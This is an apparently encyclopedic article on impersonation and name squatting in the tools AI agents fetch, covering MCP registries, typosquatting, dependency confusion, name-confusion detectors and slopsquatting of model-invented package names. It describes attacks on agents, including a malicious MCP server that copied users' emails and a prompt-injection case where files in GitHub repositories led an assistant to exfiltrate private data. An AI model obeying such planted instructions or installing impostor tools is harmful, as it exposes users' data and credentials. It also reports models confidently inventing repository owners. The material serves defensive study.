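# Impersonation and name squatting in AI agent tools, models and identities

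## How agents find tools and models, and what it means for one to be authentic

Impersonation, in the software that AI agents use, means falsely presenting a tool, model or agent as coming from a particular party. One common form is squatting, in which someone registers a name expecting others to mistake it for somebody else's or use it as if it were. People who install software had to watch for both practices long before AI agents existed. An agent, however, can search for a tool, choose one and start using it in the middle of a task, sometimes without any person having looked at the name.

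### What agents fetch, and by what names

*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that repeatedly consults a large language model to plan, acts on outside tools and services, and observes the results. If the tools at hand do not suffice, the agent can query some source for new ones as part of this loop and add what it finds to its working set. An agent can also start from a fixed list chosen by a company or an administrator, whereas tools found through an open internet search may come from anyone.

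Much of what agents fetch sits in a registry, a service that maps names to software, tool servers or skills so that others can find and install them. The oldest kind is the package registry, which stores bundles of code that a developer or an agent installs by name; npm does this for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Some names include a namespace, a part that identifies the publisher, which npm calls a "scope". According to npm's *About scopes*, every user and organisation receives a scope matching its own name, so two publishers can each have a package with the same name. But npm also accepts packages without a scope, and an unscoped name goes to whoever registers it first. In June 2026 the open vulnerability database OSV published *MAL-2026-5481*, a record of a package that had taken the unscoped name of an official, scoped database tool. The package sent out details of the user's machine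 as soon as anyone installed it.

A model hub is a registry for AI models. Hugging Face, the largest public hub, hosts more than two million models, each in a version-controlled folder with a "model card" describing the model's limits and biases. A model's full name has the form author/model, where "author" is the namespace of a user or organisation and "model" is the model's title.

A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions it can call, such as querying a database or sending a message. Agents usually reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP's documented architecture, the application the user runs is the host. It opens a separate client for each server, handles permissions and consent, and does not share the full conversation with the servers. A server may be a program on the user's own machine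 or a remote service.

The base protocol has no way to find servers, so someone has to supply an address or a launch command. To fill that gap, the project launched a preview of an official MCP Registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry stores metadata rather than code: a server's name, a description, and where to get the package or reach the service. Names are based on a web domain or GitHub account, written in reverse order, as in com.example/server, and only someone who has proved control of that domain or account can publish under it.

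A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a format in which the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup and opens the rest of a skill only when it looks relevant. The name and description therefore largely determine when the agent uses a skill, and the skill's author writes both.

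Agents also deal with other agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card" at a fixed path on a web domain. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the card states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The protocol treats the agent as opaque, meaning that a caller does not see its tools, memory, model or plan, and so has to rely mostly on the operator's own description.

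### Sending the invoices

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to email this month's invoices to customers, and the agent has no email tool.

1. The host searches a registry for one. The official MCP Registry is meant for marketplaces rather than for hosts, so the search probably goes to a marketplace that copies the official entries, perhaps once an hour. The registry vouches for one fact: whoever published com.example/mail had control of example.com. The marketplace may add ratings or screening of its own.

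2. The agent reads the descriptions that come back. Only the publisher vouches for these. In its launch announcement, Model Context Protocol called the entries "self-reported information".

3. The agent picks a server, and the host may ask the owner to approve the choice. An approval adds little if the owner sees only the publisher's name and description. The same weakness returns once the server is connected, because the model then chooses among its functions by their descriptions, which Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, describe as free text that the protocol does not validate.

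4. The host installs the package. The registry entry points to npm or a similar service, which vouches that a particular account uploaded this file under this name. For some package types the MCP Registry makes a further check. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires a Docker image, for instance, to carry a label that repeats the server's registered name. The MCP Registry leaves the search for malicious code to the package registries and the marketplaces. If the server is remote, there is nothing to install and the agent simply connects to the listed address. Here the registry vouches for less than one might expect: according to Model Context Protocol's *Remote servers*, it does not verify that the publisher controls that address.

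5. The agent passes over the key to the firm's email account, and then the invoices. The host can keep the rest of the conversation away from the server. Nobody vouches for what the server's operator does with the key.

No one has checked that the server comes from the email company whose service it uses. MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically, and Shen and colleagues note that trust rests only on a web address or a local file path. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each known attack on MCP to the layer that could stop it earliest: the model provider, host, client, server, network connection or registry. It also maps existing defences onto these layers and finds that most protect individual tools, with persistent gaps at the host, the connection and the software supply chain. In the invoice errand, choosing a server and installing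 its package both fall largely into those gaps.

In September 2025, Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, learned that an npm package called postmark-mcp was copying users' emails to an outside server. Postmark had never published its tool server on npm. A genuine project of the same name was on GitHub, and the npm package copied its code and added a single line, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. The package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week. Postmark says the impostor built trust over fifteen versions before adding a backdoor in the sixteenth. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. If both accounts are right, the impostor spent about two days building trust.

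Postmark now tells customers to avoid any package that uses its name but does not appear in its official documentation. Customers who follow this advice start from a company they already know and follow its link to the package, instead of starting from a package and guessing which company it comes from, as in the invoice example.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a tool is "the real one" may want to know whether it is the intended tool, who published it, whether it has been changed, or whether it is safe. A good answer to any one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

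An authentic tool can still be unsafe. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a genuine and widely used program for connecting to remote tool servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. Anyone who had installed mcp-remote had the program they meant to install, from its real publisher and in the form its publisher had released. The same is true when an attacker uses the publisher's own account to slip malicious code into a release.

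A harmless lookalike fails in a different way, because it is not the item the user wanted. npm suggests that an organisation use its scope to keep a modified copy, or fork, of someone else's package under the original name, and gives the example @wombat/request. A user who wanted the original "request" but installed the fork has the wrong package, even though the fork correctly identifies its publisher, nobody has altered it since publication, and it may be safe.

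An agent can also get the right code from the wrong party. If a stranger uploads an exact copy of a company's tool under the company's name, the copy works just like the original today, but the stranger will write the next version. The early releases of postmark-mcp were apparently exact or near-exact copies of this kind, and a scan for malicious code would have found little in them.

When a genuine publisher fixes a bug, the new release no longer matches the old one, but it is still authentic and is safer than before. A record can also stay the same while the thing it describes changes. The Model Context Protocol registry does not let publishers edit a version's entry after publication, but the operator of a remote server can replace the program behind the listed address at any time.

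Authenticity concerns who published an item. The glossary entry *authenticity*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "the property that data originated from its purported source". The entry also lists a looser definition that includes being "verified and trusted", which is closer to everyday usage. The narrow definition is more useful because it separates origin from safety. An authentic tool comes from the party people think it comes from, but that party may be careless or hostile. Authenticity also depends on what people take the item to be. For example, @wombat/request is authentic as the work of wombat, and inauthentic only to someone who believes the original maintainers made it.

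### What cryptography can settle

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file. TechTarget's *digital signature* notes that changing even a single character produces a different value, so anyone who recorded the hash of a good copy can tell whether a later copy is identical. The recorded hash has to come from a reliable source, because an impostor who supplies both the file and the hash will make sure they match. The MCP Registry requires publishers to state a hash for one of its package types but does not validate it, so the hash is useful only if the installing software compares it with the file.

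A digital signature adds evidence of a file's origin. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. NIST's *digital signature* states that a proper signature verifies where data came from and that it is intact, and prevents the signer from later denying that they signed it. The signature directly proves only that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, not that the signer is Postmark.

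A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or web domain. Certificate authorities issue certificates and often have their own from other authorities. IEEE describes how the resulting chain gives grounds for trusting a key if it ends at an authority the checker already trusts.

The chain must end at a trust anchor, which is a key, domain or authority that the checker accepts without further proof. One definition in NIST's *trust anchor* is a key that people trust because it is built into their hardware or software, or reached them by some other secure route, rather than because another party vouches for it. Web browsers ship with a list of trusted authorities. Everything further down the chain is only as trustworthy as that list and the care taken by the authorities on it.

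A hash can show that a file is unchanged, and a signature backed by certificates can show who published it, but neither can show whether it is the item the owner of the small firm had in mind. An impostor can buy a domain, obtain a valid certificate for it and sign every release. Jimenez and colleagues similarly point out that a certificate for a domain does not by itself establish trust in the agent behind the domain.

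### Impersonation, account takeover and hidden instructions

In impersonation, the attacker uses their own account but imitates someone else through a name, description, branding or false credentials. Impersonation includes typosquatting, which uses a misspelling or close variant of a known name, and the postmark-mcp case. A careful check of the publisher can expose the attacker, because the account isn't the real publisher's.

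Account takeover leaves no such clue. The attacker gains control of the genuine publisher's account, for example by stealing a password, and releases malicious code under the correct name and namespace. If the attacker also has the signing key, the signature is valid too. Defence depends on the publisher's own security, on somebody noticing quickly, and on users not accepting every new version as soon as it appears.

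Hidden instructions can mislead an agent even when the tool and the account are both authentic. Language models receive instructions and fetched text through the same channel, and can mistake one for the other. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in early 2025 in which malicious files were placed in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A developer's assistant read one of the files through a tool for reading repositories, followed the instructions in it, and used another tool to send out data from private repositories. Checking the origin of the reading tool would not have prevented this, because the malicious instructions were in the file.

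Shen and colleagues treat server impersonation and instructions hidden in fetched content as separate problems. They recommend cryptographic controls such as signed tool listings for the first, and for the second they want the host to isolate fetched content from the commands the model obeys. One attacker can use both methods, since whoever publishes a fake tool also writes its description, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Anthropic's advice on skills, which covers this mixed case, is to install them from trusted sources and, when a source is less trusted, to read the bundled files first, looking especially for instructions that send the agent to outside addresses.

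## Lookalike names in package registries

Many package managers, the programs that fetch and install packages, identify a package only by its name. If a developer or an agent requests a slightly wrong name and a package with that name exists, the package manager installs it without warning. Package confusion exploits this by giving a package a name that others will mistake for that of a different package. It covers both typosquatting and the use of names that a typing error would not produce.

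SLSA (2024), a project that publishes guidelines for securing the software supply chain, traces typosquatting and a related attack, dependency confusion, to this same reliance on names. These attacks take little effort, and the attacker's code can run as soon as installation begins. When Google (2022) looked for malicious behaviour in open-source packages, the vast majority of the malicious packages it detected used one of these two attacks.

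### How names mislead

Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, collected 1,232 documented attacks, mostly on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language), and sorted them by hand into 13 categories. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, added four more after talking to security analysts who also watch registries where names include a publisher or a web address. Five kinds matter most here, and each has a published example:

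| What changes | Genuine name | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | express | experss |
| Order of the words | python-nmap | nmap-python |
| Scope | @cicada/render | cicada-render |
| A word, for one of similar meaning | bz2file | bzip |
| Publisher | boltdb (a publisher of Go packages) | boltdb-go |

Typing errors explain fewer attacks than the word "typosquatting" suggests. In 82% of the attacks that Neupane and colleagues studied, the name fitted a more specific pattern than a one-character change. That share drops to 43% without one campaign against RubyGems, in which somebody mass-produced more than 700 names by altering hyphens and underscores. Seven campaigns account for 1,077 of the 1,232 attacks, so the percentages mostly reflect the habits of a few attackers. In a count by the security company Sonatype, the most common technique was instead adding a suffix to a known name, which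 made up 43.6% of cases according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. Popular frameworks have many plugins and add-ons, so an extra word at the end of a name looks routine.

Neupane and colleagues asked 64 people with programming experience to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely they were to misremember or mistype one package name as another. At least two of three raters gave a score of 4 or more to 79% of the pairs with reordered words, but to only 31% of the pairs where one word was swapped for another of similar meaning. The similar-meaning pairs were not rated significantly more confusable than names paired at random. However, a program had picked the pairs, and it had very few real attacks that used similar meanings to learn from, so the low score may reflect poor picks. A language model choosing between two packages may also confuse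 different names than people do.

### Whether a harmless lookalike counts

Neupane and colleagues define a package confusion attack as one that requires a malicious package. Jiang and colleagues define a broader "package confusion threat", in which the name imitates a trusted package and the uploader intends to deceive developers into installing code that is malicious or may become so. They call threats stealthy if the code is not malicious yet but may become so.

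The definitions differ on cases like loadsh, an npm package described in *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020). Its name swaps two letters of lodash, which had over 27 million downloads a week. The package was an exact copy of one lodash release and contained nothing malicious. Sixty-three other packages depended on it. The researchers emailed their maintainers, and all three who replied said they had meant to use lodash.

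Under the narrower definition, loadsh was not an attack, and Neupane and colleagues describe it as an attempt to stop someone malicious from taking the name. Under the broader one, the answer depends on the uploader's intent. A placeholder meant to protect others is no threat, but the same files would be one if the uploader planned a malicious update. Nobody can determine that intent by reading the package, and the early releases of postmark-mcp, the fake email tool server, posed the same difficulty.

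The broader definition seems better for agents, since software that updates itself will receive whatever the uploader publishes next. But it requires somebody to guess at the uploader's intentions, so any count of "threats" includes those guesses.

Neither definition captures what went wrong for users of loadsh. It was a copy of lodash that wasn't kept up to date, so they were left with a security flaw that lodash's maintainers had already fixed. Taylor and colleagues count such cases because they call a package a typosquat if its name is confusable with a popular one, whatever the uploader intended. npm's security team agreed that loadsh was a typosquat, marked it as deprecated and took over the name.

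### Mistakes by people and by machines

Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, studied how often people install the wrong package by mistake in 2016 for a thesis, *Typosquatting in Programming Language Package Managers*. He uploaded 214 packages to npm, PyPI and RubyGems under names close to those of popular packages, or of modules that already come with Python. Each package carried a harmless script that told the user about the mistake and notified a university server. Within a few months, the server had received notices from more than 17,000 internet addresses.

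Those notices are better evidence than download counts, because they show that the code ran. Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues (2021), in *I Know What You Imported Last Summer*, mention close to 500,000 downloads of packages that experimenters had named after modules built into Python. They also found 1,083 protective lookalikes on PyPI, uploaded by volunteers calling themselves "The Guardians", which stop with an error message suggesting the original package. These had over 250,000 downloads in total. But automated mirrors and security scanners download everything, and Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate by npm's creators that a package can be downloaded up to 50 times a day without any developer installing it. The Guardians' packages averaged about 230 downloads each, so many of those downloads may have been automated. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran a 210-day test on public registries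 for container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software, and confirmed that people mistype names and download images they did not want.

Dependency confusion can work even when everyone spells the package name correctly. Many companies keep private packages in an internal registry, and some build tools look for a name in both the internal and the public registry and take the higher version number. *Dependency Confusion* (2021), by the security researcher Alex Birsan, describes how he collected the names of private packages, partly from code that companies had published by accident, and registered them on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. His packages reported basic details of any machine that installed them. More than 35 organisations were affected, including Apple and Microsoft. Birsan tested only companies that permitted it, through public bounty programmes or private agreements, and they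 paid him over $130,000.

UnveilTech's *Dependency confusion* (2026) reports finding the same misconfigurations in customers' systems five years later, though the company sells scans for them. In May, Microsoft (2026) described 33 malicious npm packages that used dependency confusion to collect information about developers' machines. The package listings imitated those of a large company, with invented homepages, bug trackers and engineering teams.

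A check for similar names cannot catch this, because the public registry has no list of private names to compare with. Endor Labs, a security vendor, recommends setting the package manager to take internal packages only from the internal registry, and putting them in a scope the company owns. The company also has to claim that scope on the public registry, or a stranger can register it as easily as Birsan registered the bare names.

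Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was an early example of a machine misinterpreting a name for its user. Alexa's "skills" are third-party voice applications that users open by saying their names. For *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues played Alexa 11,460 recordings of American speakers, many times over, and found that it repeatedly made the same errors on some words. They then built skills under the misheard names. In a test environment, 25 of 27 such skills opened at least once in response to the original word. The speaker had said the right name, so taking more care would not have prevented the error.

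Typing errors are scattered, so a squatter has to guess which ones will occur. The researchers could find Alexa's errors in advance by testing it, and every user of the same system was exposed to the same errors. Language models can likewise generate the same nonexistent package names repeatedly.

### Why most name alarms are false

SpellBound, the tool that found loadsh, works inside the package manager and warns users about suspicious names. Before installation, it checks every package, including dependencies the user didn't type. If a package has fewer than 15,000 downloads a week and its name resembles that of a package with more, SpellBound shows both names and prompts the user to confirm before continuing. It checks for six kinds of resemblance, including a missing letter, two swapped letters and words in a different order.

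SpellBound would have produced about one warning for every 200 to 1,000 installs on npm and PyPI, a modest burden for a developer. Its six signals matched about 60% of the past attacks that npm had labelled typosquatting. Taylor and colleagues accepted the misses because flagging every one-letter difference would have produced an unmanageable number of warnings. They did not have to deal with agents working alone, when there may be nobody to answer SpellBound's prompt.

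Similar names are common for innocent reasons. Bagmar and colleagues found that 41% of PyPI packages had a name within three single-character edits of another package's name. On npm, packages already used more than half of the possible three-letter names. Two npm packages, object-assign and object.assign, each had over ten million downloads a week in 2020.

When attacks are rare, even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 new packages reach a registry and 100 of them are attacks. The detector catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 packages, or 4,995. Analysts then receive 5,085 alerts, of which less than 2% are correct.

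In general, if *b* is the share of packages that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the alarm catches, and *f* the share of harmless packages it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would barely change the result. Cutting false alarms from 5% of harmless packages to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 15%. The same formula shows why a detector can look better in tests than it does in use. On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless packages, about 95% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

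Neupane and colleagues ran their rules for detecting confusable names over the whole of npm and compared the results with databases of known malware. Of 275,910 packages with confusable names, 278 were known to be malicious, about one in a thousand. Among 150,000 packages with unremarkable names, there were 40. Packages with confusable names were therefore almost four times as likely to be known malware, but 99.9% of them were not. The databases surely missed some malware, but they would have to have missed a great deal to change these proportions much. Similar names are therefore better used to select packages for closer review than to block them.

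### Adding metadata: ConfuGuard

Jiang and colleagues built their detector, ConfuGuard, to reduce false alarms. The 2025 version covers npm, PyPI, RubyGems, Maven (for Java), Go and Hugging Face.

The researchers first checked how long attackers wait before adding malware. Among 240 npm packages with confusing names and confirmed malware, most contained the malware on the first day, but attackers seem to have added it to 32 (13.3%) five or more days after release. The researchers dated the malware to the last version before npm removed the package, which overstates the wait if an earlier version already contained it. Because all 240 packages turned malicious, the 13.3% is not the chance that a harmless lookalike will become malicious. According to the published dates, the attacker behind postmark-mcp waited about two days, so the package would not have met the five-day threshold for being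 counted as stealthy.

The detector first lists the popular packages in each registry, on the assumption that attackers imitate popular packages. It then compares other names with that list, both by spelling and with a language-processing model trained on 9.1 million package names, which can match names related in meaning, such as "meta" and "facebook". The detector checks the remaining packages against a set of metadata rules. These rules treat a package as less suspicious if it does a different job from the package it resembles, shares a maintainer with it, has complete documentation or has a long record of releases. A language model applies the rules that require reading a description. The detector combines the results into a risk score, and human analysts review the alarms.

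In the headline result, false positives fell from 77% to 13%, but the two percentages are shares of different things. The 77% comes from a random sample of packages that had confusing names and no detected malware. The researchers could still open 601 of them, and judged 464 to be benign and 137 to be stealthy threats. The 13% is 72 wrongly flagged packages out of 543, a total that appears to combine the 72 with 391 benign packages that ConfuGuard rightly let through and 80 stealthy threats that it rightly flagged. If the later figure is calculated like the 77%, as a share of the flagged packages in the sample, it is 72 out of 152, or 47%, which is still a large improvement. But ConfuGuard also let through 56 packages that the researchers had judged to be stealthy threats, and more than 50 of 443 that contained malware.

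A company that sells security scanning then used ConfuGuard on live registries for three months, and its analysts confirmed 301 threats. Only 63 of these were malware. Another 230 were "stealthy", meaning an analyst judged the name and circumstances deceptive although the code was not yet harmful. The analysts had sorted 1,561 packages in total, and the other 1,260 were counted as false positives, largely because stealthy cases are hard to confirm and analysts left them unreviewed. A further 37,266 flagged packages had not yet been sorted. After a customer complained that a false alarm about its package had damaged its reputation, the researchers added a list of approved organisations.

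*ConfuGuard*, the final version for the 2026 ICSE software engineering conference, supersedes these numbers. It covers seven registries, reports that false positives fell from 80% to 28%, and counts 630 confirmed attacks. Checking the metadata adds an average of 14 seconds per package, which a registry can tolerate more easily than a person waiting for an install.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, tested ConfuGuard on packages from its own deployment. When it called a package confusing, it was right 55% of the time, and it found 53% of the confusing packages. These were hard cases, since analysts had handled every one, and the researchers were presenting a competing system. Their system scored 63% and 64% on the same measures. It also compares the two packages' contents, including their size, files, dependencies and code, on the assumption that an impostor's code will differ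 noticeably from the original's. That assumption is reasonable for a small password stealer posing as a large library, but weak for a near-exact copy like postmark-mcp.

Metadata has a similar limit, since the uploader writes most of it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can game their signals, and fake homepages and bug trackers like those Microsoft described can make a listing look complete. The rules should work best on signals that are slow or hard to fake, such as a maintainer the two packages really share.

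### What npm and PyPI do about similar names

Since 2017 npm has refused new unscoped names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation, and it suggests publishing under a scope instead. According to its documentation, npm can also detect typosquatting and block such packages. PyPI ignores capitalization in names and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character. According to its help pages, it also rejects names that are too similar to an existing project's or that match a module in Python's standard library. The standard library rule excludes some of the names Tschacher used.

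Jiang and colleagues say the checks at both registries measure spelling distance. Such checks can stop misspellings such as experss, but they do little to stop bzip, which resembles bz2file mostly in meaning, or a familiar name with a plausible word added.

A package with a lookalike name may stay in a registry once it is published. When Neupane and colleagues sent npm their findings, staff told them to use the malware report form and explained that they investigate violations of npm's terms, which do not forbid confusing names. npm can act against a harmless lookalike, as it did when it took over loadsh three years earlier, but its terms do not require it to.

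Some publishers protect their packages by registering likely lookalike names before anyone else does. Amazon registered 15 additional names on PyPI for one encryption package, mostly spelling and hyphenation variants. This helps against simple mistakes, but it cannot cover every synonym and suffix, and it takes names that others might have wanted for legitimate projects.

### Registries with publisher namespaces

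Once every package name includes its publisher, a squatter no longer gains much by claiming a good title first. Matching titles also stop being a warning sign, so a detector that compared only titles would constantly raise false alarms. ConfuGuard therefore compares the publisher and the title separately, which also keeps it from flagging a publisher's own related packages.

Impersonators can imitate the publisher's name instead of the package's, as with boltdb-go, and similar cases have appeared on Hugging Face. A registry can verify that whoever publishes as boltdb-go controls that account, but a newcomer can't learn from this check that the well-known publisher is boltdb. Someone who searches by function, as the agent did in the invoice errand, has no particular publisher in mind to compare the name with.

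Imitating a package by changing its scope requires a registry that accepts names both with and without a scope, as npm does. The official MCP Registry requires a namespace in every name, so nobody can publish a name without one. An entry may still point to an unscoped npm package, whose name follows npm's older rules.

Go package names usually begin with the address where the code is stored, so an attacker can imitate the domain. ConfuGuard found malware under domains that resembled mirrors of GitHub. The same trick could work in the MCP Registry, where namespaces can also come from domains.

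Popularity is a less reliable signal in newer registries. SpellBound and ConfuGuard both treat the popular package as the genuine one, which is reasonable on npm because it has a long record of downloads. Maven and Go publish no download counts, so ConfuGuard estimates popularity there from other signs of use. In a young registry, the impostor may arrive before the original has any users, or even before the original is listed, as postmark-mcp did on npm. Neupane and colleagues have a category for packages that borrow a company's name without copying a particular package, but they wrote no detector for it because a brand in a name is too weak a signal alone. The signal is even weaker for tool servers, because honest developers often name them after the services they connect to.

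## Names that language models invent

When a language model writes code, it often takes package names from what it learned in training. Some of the names it produces don't belong to any package, and researchers call these package hallucinations. Slopsquatting is registering such a name in the expectation that models will keep recommending it and that developers or agents will install whatever is published under it.

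Slopsquatting differs from typosquatting in that the model, not the developer, gets the name wrong, so a developer who copies the name exactly still installs the wrong package. The same error can reach many users, as with the words Alexa mishears. The invented name doesn't have to resemble a real one, so a check for similar names may miss it.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). About half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. They collected the install commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code required and which would help with the task. They then compared the package names with complete lists from PyPI and npm.

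On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. All the commercial models came from OpenAI's GPT series, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate among them, at 3.59%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

To test whether the errors were random, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Restricting the models to their most likely words did not lower the rate of invented names. Many of these names therefore seem to be a model's consistent answers rather than random errors.

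Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character edits of a real package's name, and almost half were at least six edits away. Another 8.7% of the Python names belonged to real npm packages, so the model had apparently confused Python with JavaScript.

### Newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The paper's fourth version, from November, replaces the figures in earlier versions.

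For that version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, using two separate methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if all the checks agreed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the answer, so that names registered after the answer still counted as invented.

Some names that look invented are legitimate. For example, Python code imports the package opencv-python as cv2, so a model that writes this import has made no mistake. Churilov excluded known import names unless a model had also given them as names to install. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting modules that come with the language as inventions had inflated measured rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.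 None of Churilov's candidates was such a module.

Churilov reports two rates:

mention rate = invented package mentions / all package mentions

generation rate = answers with at least one invented name / all answers

| Model | Mention rate | Generation rate | Refusals | Generation rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
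| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

The mention rate is the chance that a package named by the model is invented. The generation rate is closer to what a user experiences per request, but refusals lower it because they count as answers. Refusals, which here include answers without usable code, don't affect the mention rate because they name no packages. GPT-5.4-mini can therefore have the highest mention rate and the lowest generation rate.

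The last column corrects for refusals by dividing the generation rate by the share of prompts that the model did not refuse. After this correction, GPT-5.4-mini ranks in the middle. The correction is approximate because the refused prompts may have differed from the rest. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected its refusals and errors.

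All five mention rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, so leading models do not seem to have improved much on this measure in two years. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out from the others. But its rate is weak evidence about the much smaller open models that people run on their own machines, and Churilov expects some of those still have rates like those of 2024.

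The comparison between the two years is rough. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages and avoided import statements, while Churilov relied on install commands and import statements. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The models also had no search or other tools, which many agents have.

### Names that all five models share

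In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. But all five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but by Churilov's counts they account for about 42% of the 6,363 times that a model mentioned an invented name. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models.

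Just over half of the 104 most widely shared invented names are one edit away from the name of a registered package, so this group looks more like ordinary typosquatting targets than invented names in general did in 2024. Some of these near matches are accidental, since PyPI and npm together hold about five million names.

Churilov suggests that models pick up the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extend a naming convention too far. Four of the shared names are in the npm scope of Ember, a JavaScript framework. They refer to modules inside Ember's main package, but the models treat them as separate packages. Nobody outside Ember can publish in that scope, so these four are harmless.

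### How often somebody registers an invented name

Researchers tend to withhold lists of invented names because they fear attackers will register them. In April 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI and the security company Socket. A day later, the list ended up in a public code repository by mistake and stayed there for about six months, which let Churilov test whether attackers would register the names.

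Churilov wrote down the analysis plan before checking any registry. The main test compared published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often they came up. In this test, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to 2.5 points higher. People registered 25 of all 2,282 names within about six months, or roughly 1%, and the share was nearly the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

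The test detected no effect, but it could have missed a substantial one. Against a baseline of 1%, an extra 2.5 points would more than triple the number of registrations. With groups of this size, Churilov was likely to detect a rise only if it went from 1% to at least about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list that made the news might attract more attention.

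PyPI told Churilov that its rules allowed outsiders to register 41 of the PyPI names on the original list, which means that the rules blocked many others. If blocked names were more common in the published group than in the comparison group, they could have hidden an effect of publication. The experiment is weak evidence that a small leak does little harm, and it is not a good reason for researchers to stop withholding their lists.

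Not every registration is an attack. Of the 24 unpublished names that people registered, 22 now belong to packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect. Another belongs to an empty package whose publisher says it reserves the name. The last belonged to a package that had carried malware, which npm has since replaced with a placeholder. The only published name that somebody registered also led to an empty package.

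The models still suggest at least 23 names that previously hosted malware. The registries have removed the malicious packages, ten of them on PyPI, and npm now occupies 13 of the names with its own placeholders.

These cases show that attackers and models sometimes come up with the same names, but not that the attackers got the names from models. A name plausible enough for a model to invent may also appeal to an ordinary squatter. The 1% figure is compatible with the malware history because an attacker needs only one name that models suggest often, even if most invented names attract nobody for at least six months.

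Registrations also don't show how many people install the package. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and others downloaded it and built it into their own software.

### Real projects, invented owners

A model can also get the title right and invent the publisher. On GitHub, a repository's full name consists of its owner and title, but people usually remember only the title. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, gave six models only a repository's title and asked for the command to download it. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten repositories created in 2025, and 0.9% of the time for five created between 2013 and 2018.

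The older repositories were also some of the most popular on GitHub, so popularity may explain part of the gap. But the recent repositories that a model got right were all older than its official training cutoff, which suggests that the models mostly lacked the information. Their answers rarely indicated this and named an owner anyway.

Requiring a namespace in every name does not help if the model makes up the namespace. The command may then fail, fetch an unrelated project with the same title, or fetch something an attacker has placed under that name. Users can avoid the problem by giving the full name themselves.

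In one coding tool, the agent named the right owner 93.4% of the time when it had searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it had not. Spira and colleagues did not randomize which runs included a search, but it is hard to see what else could explain so large a difference. The agent skipped the search in about a third of these runs, depending partly on the model and on how the user had phrased the request. The tool would be safer if it required a search whenever the user has not given the owner. Even after searching, the agent still makes some errors, particularly when several projects share a title.

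### Why finding a package is not enough

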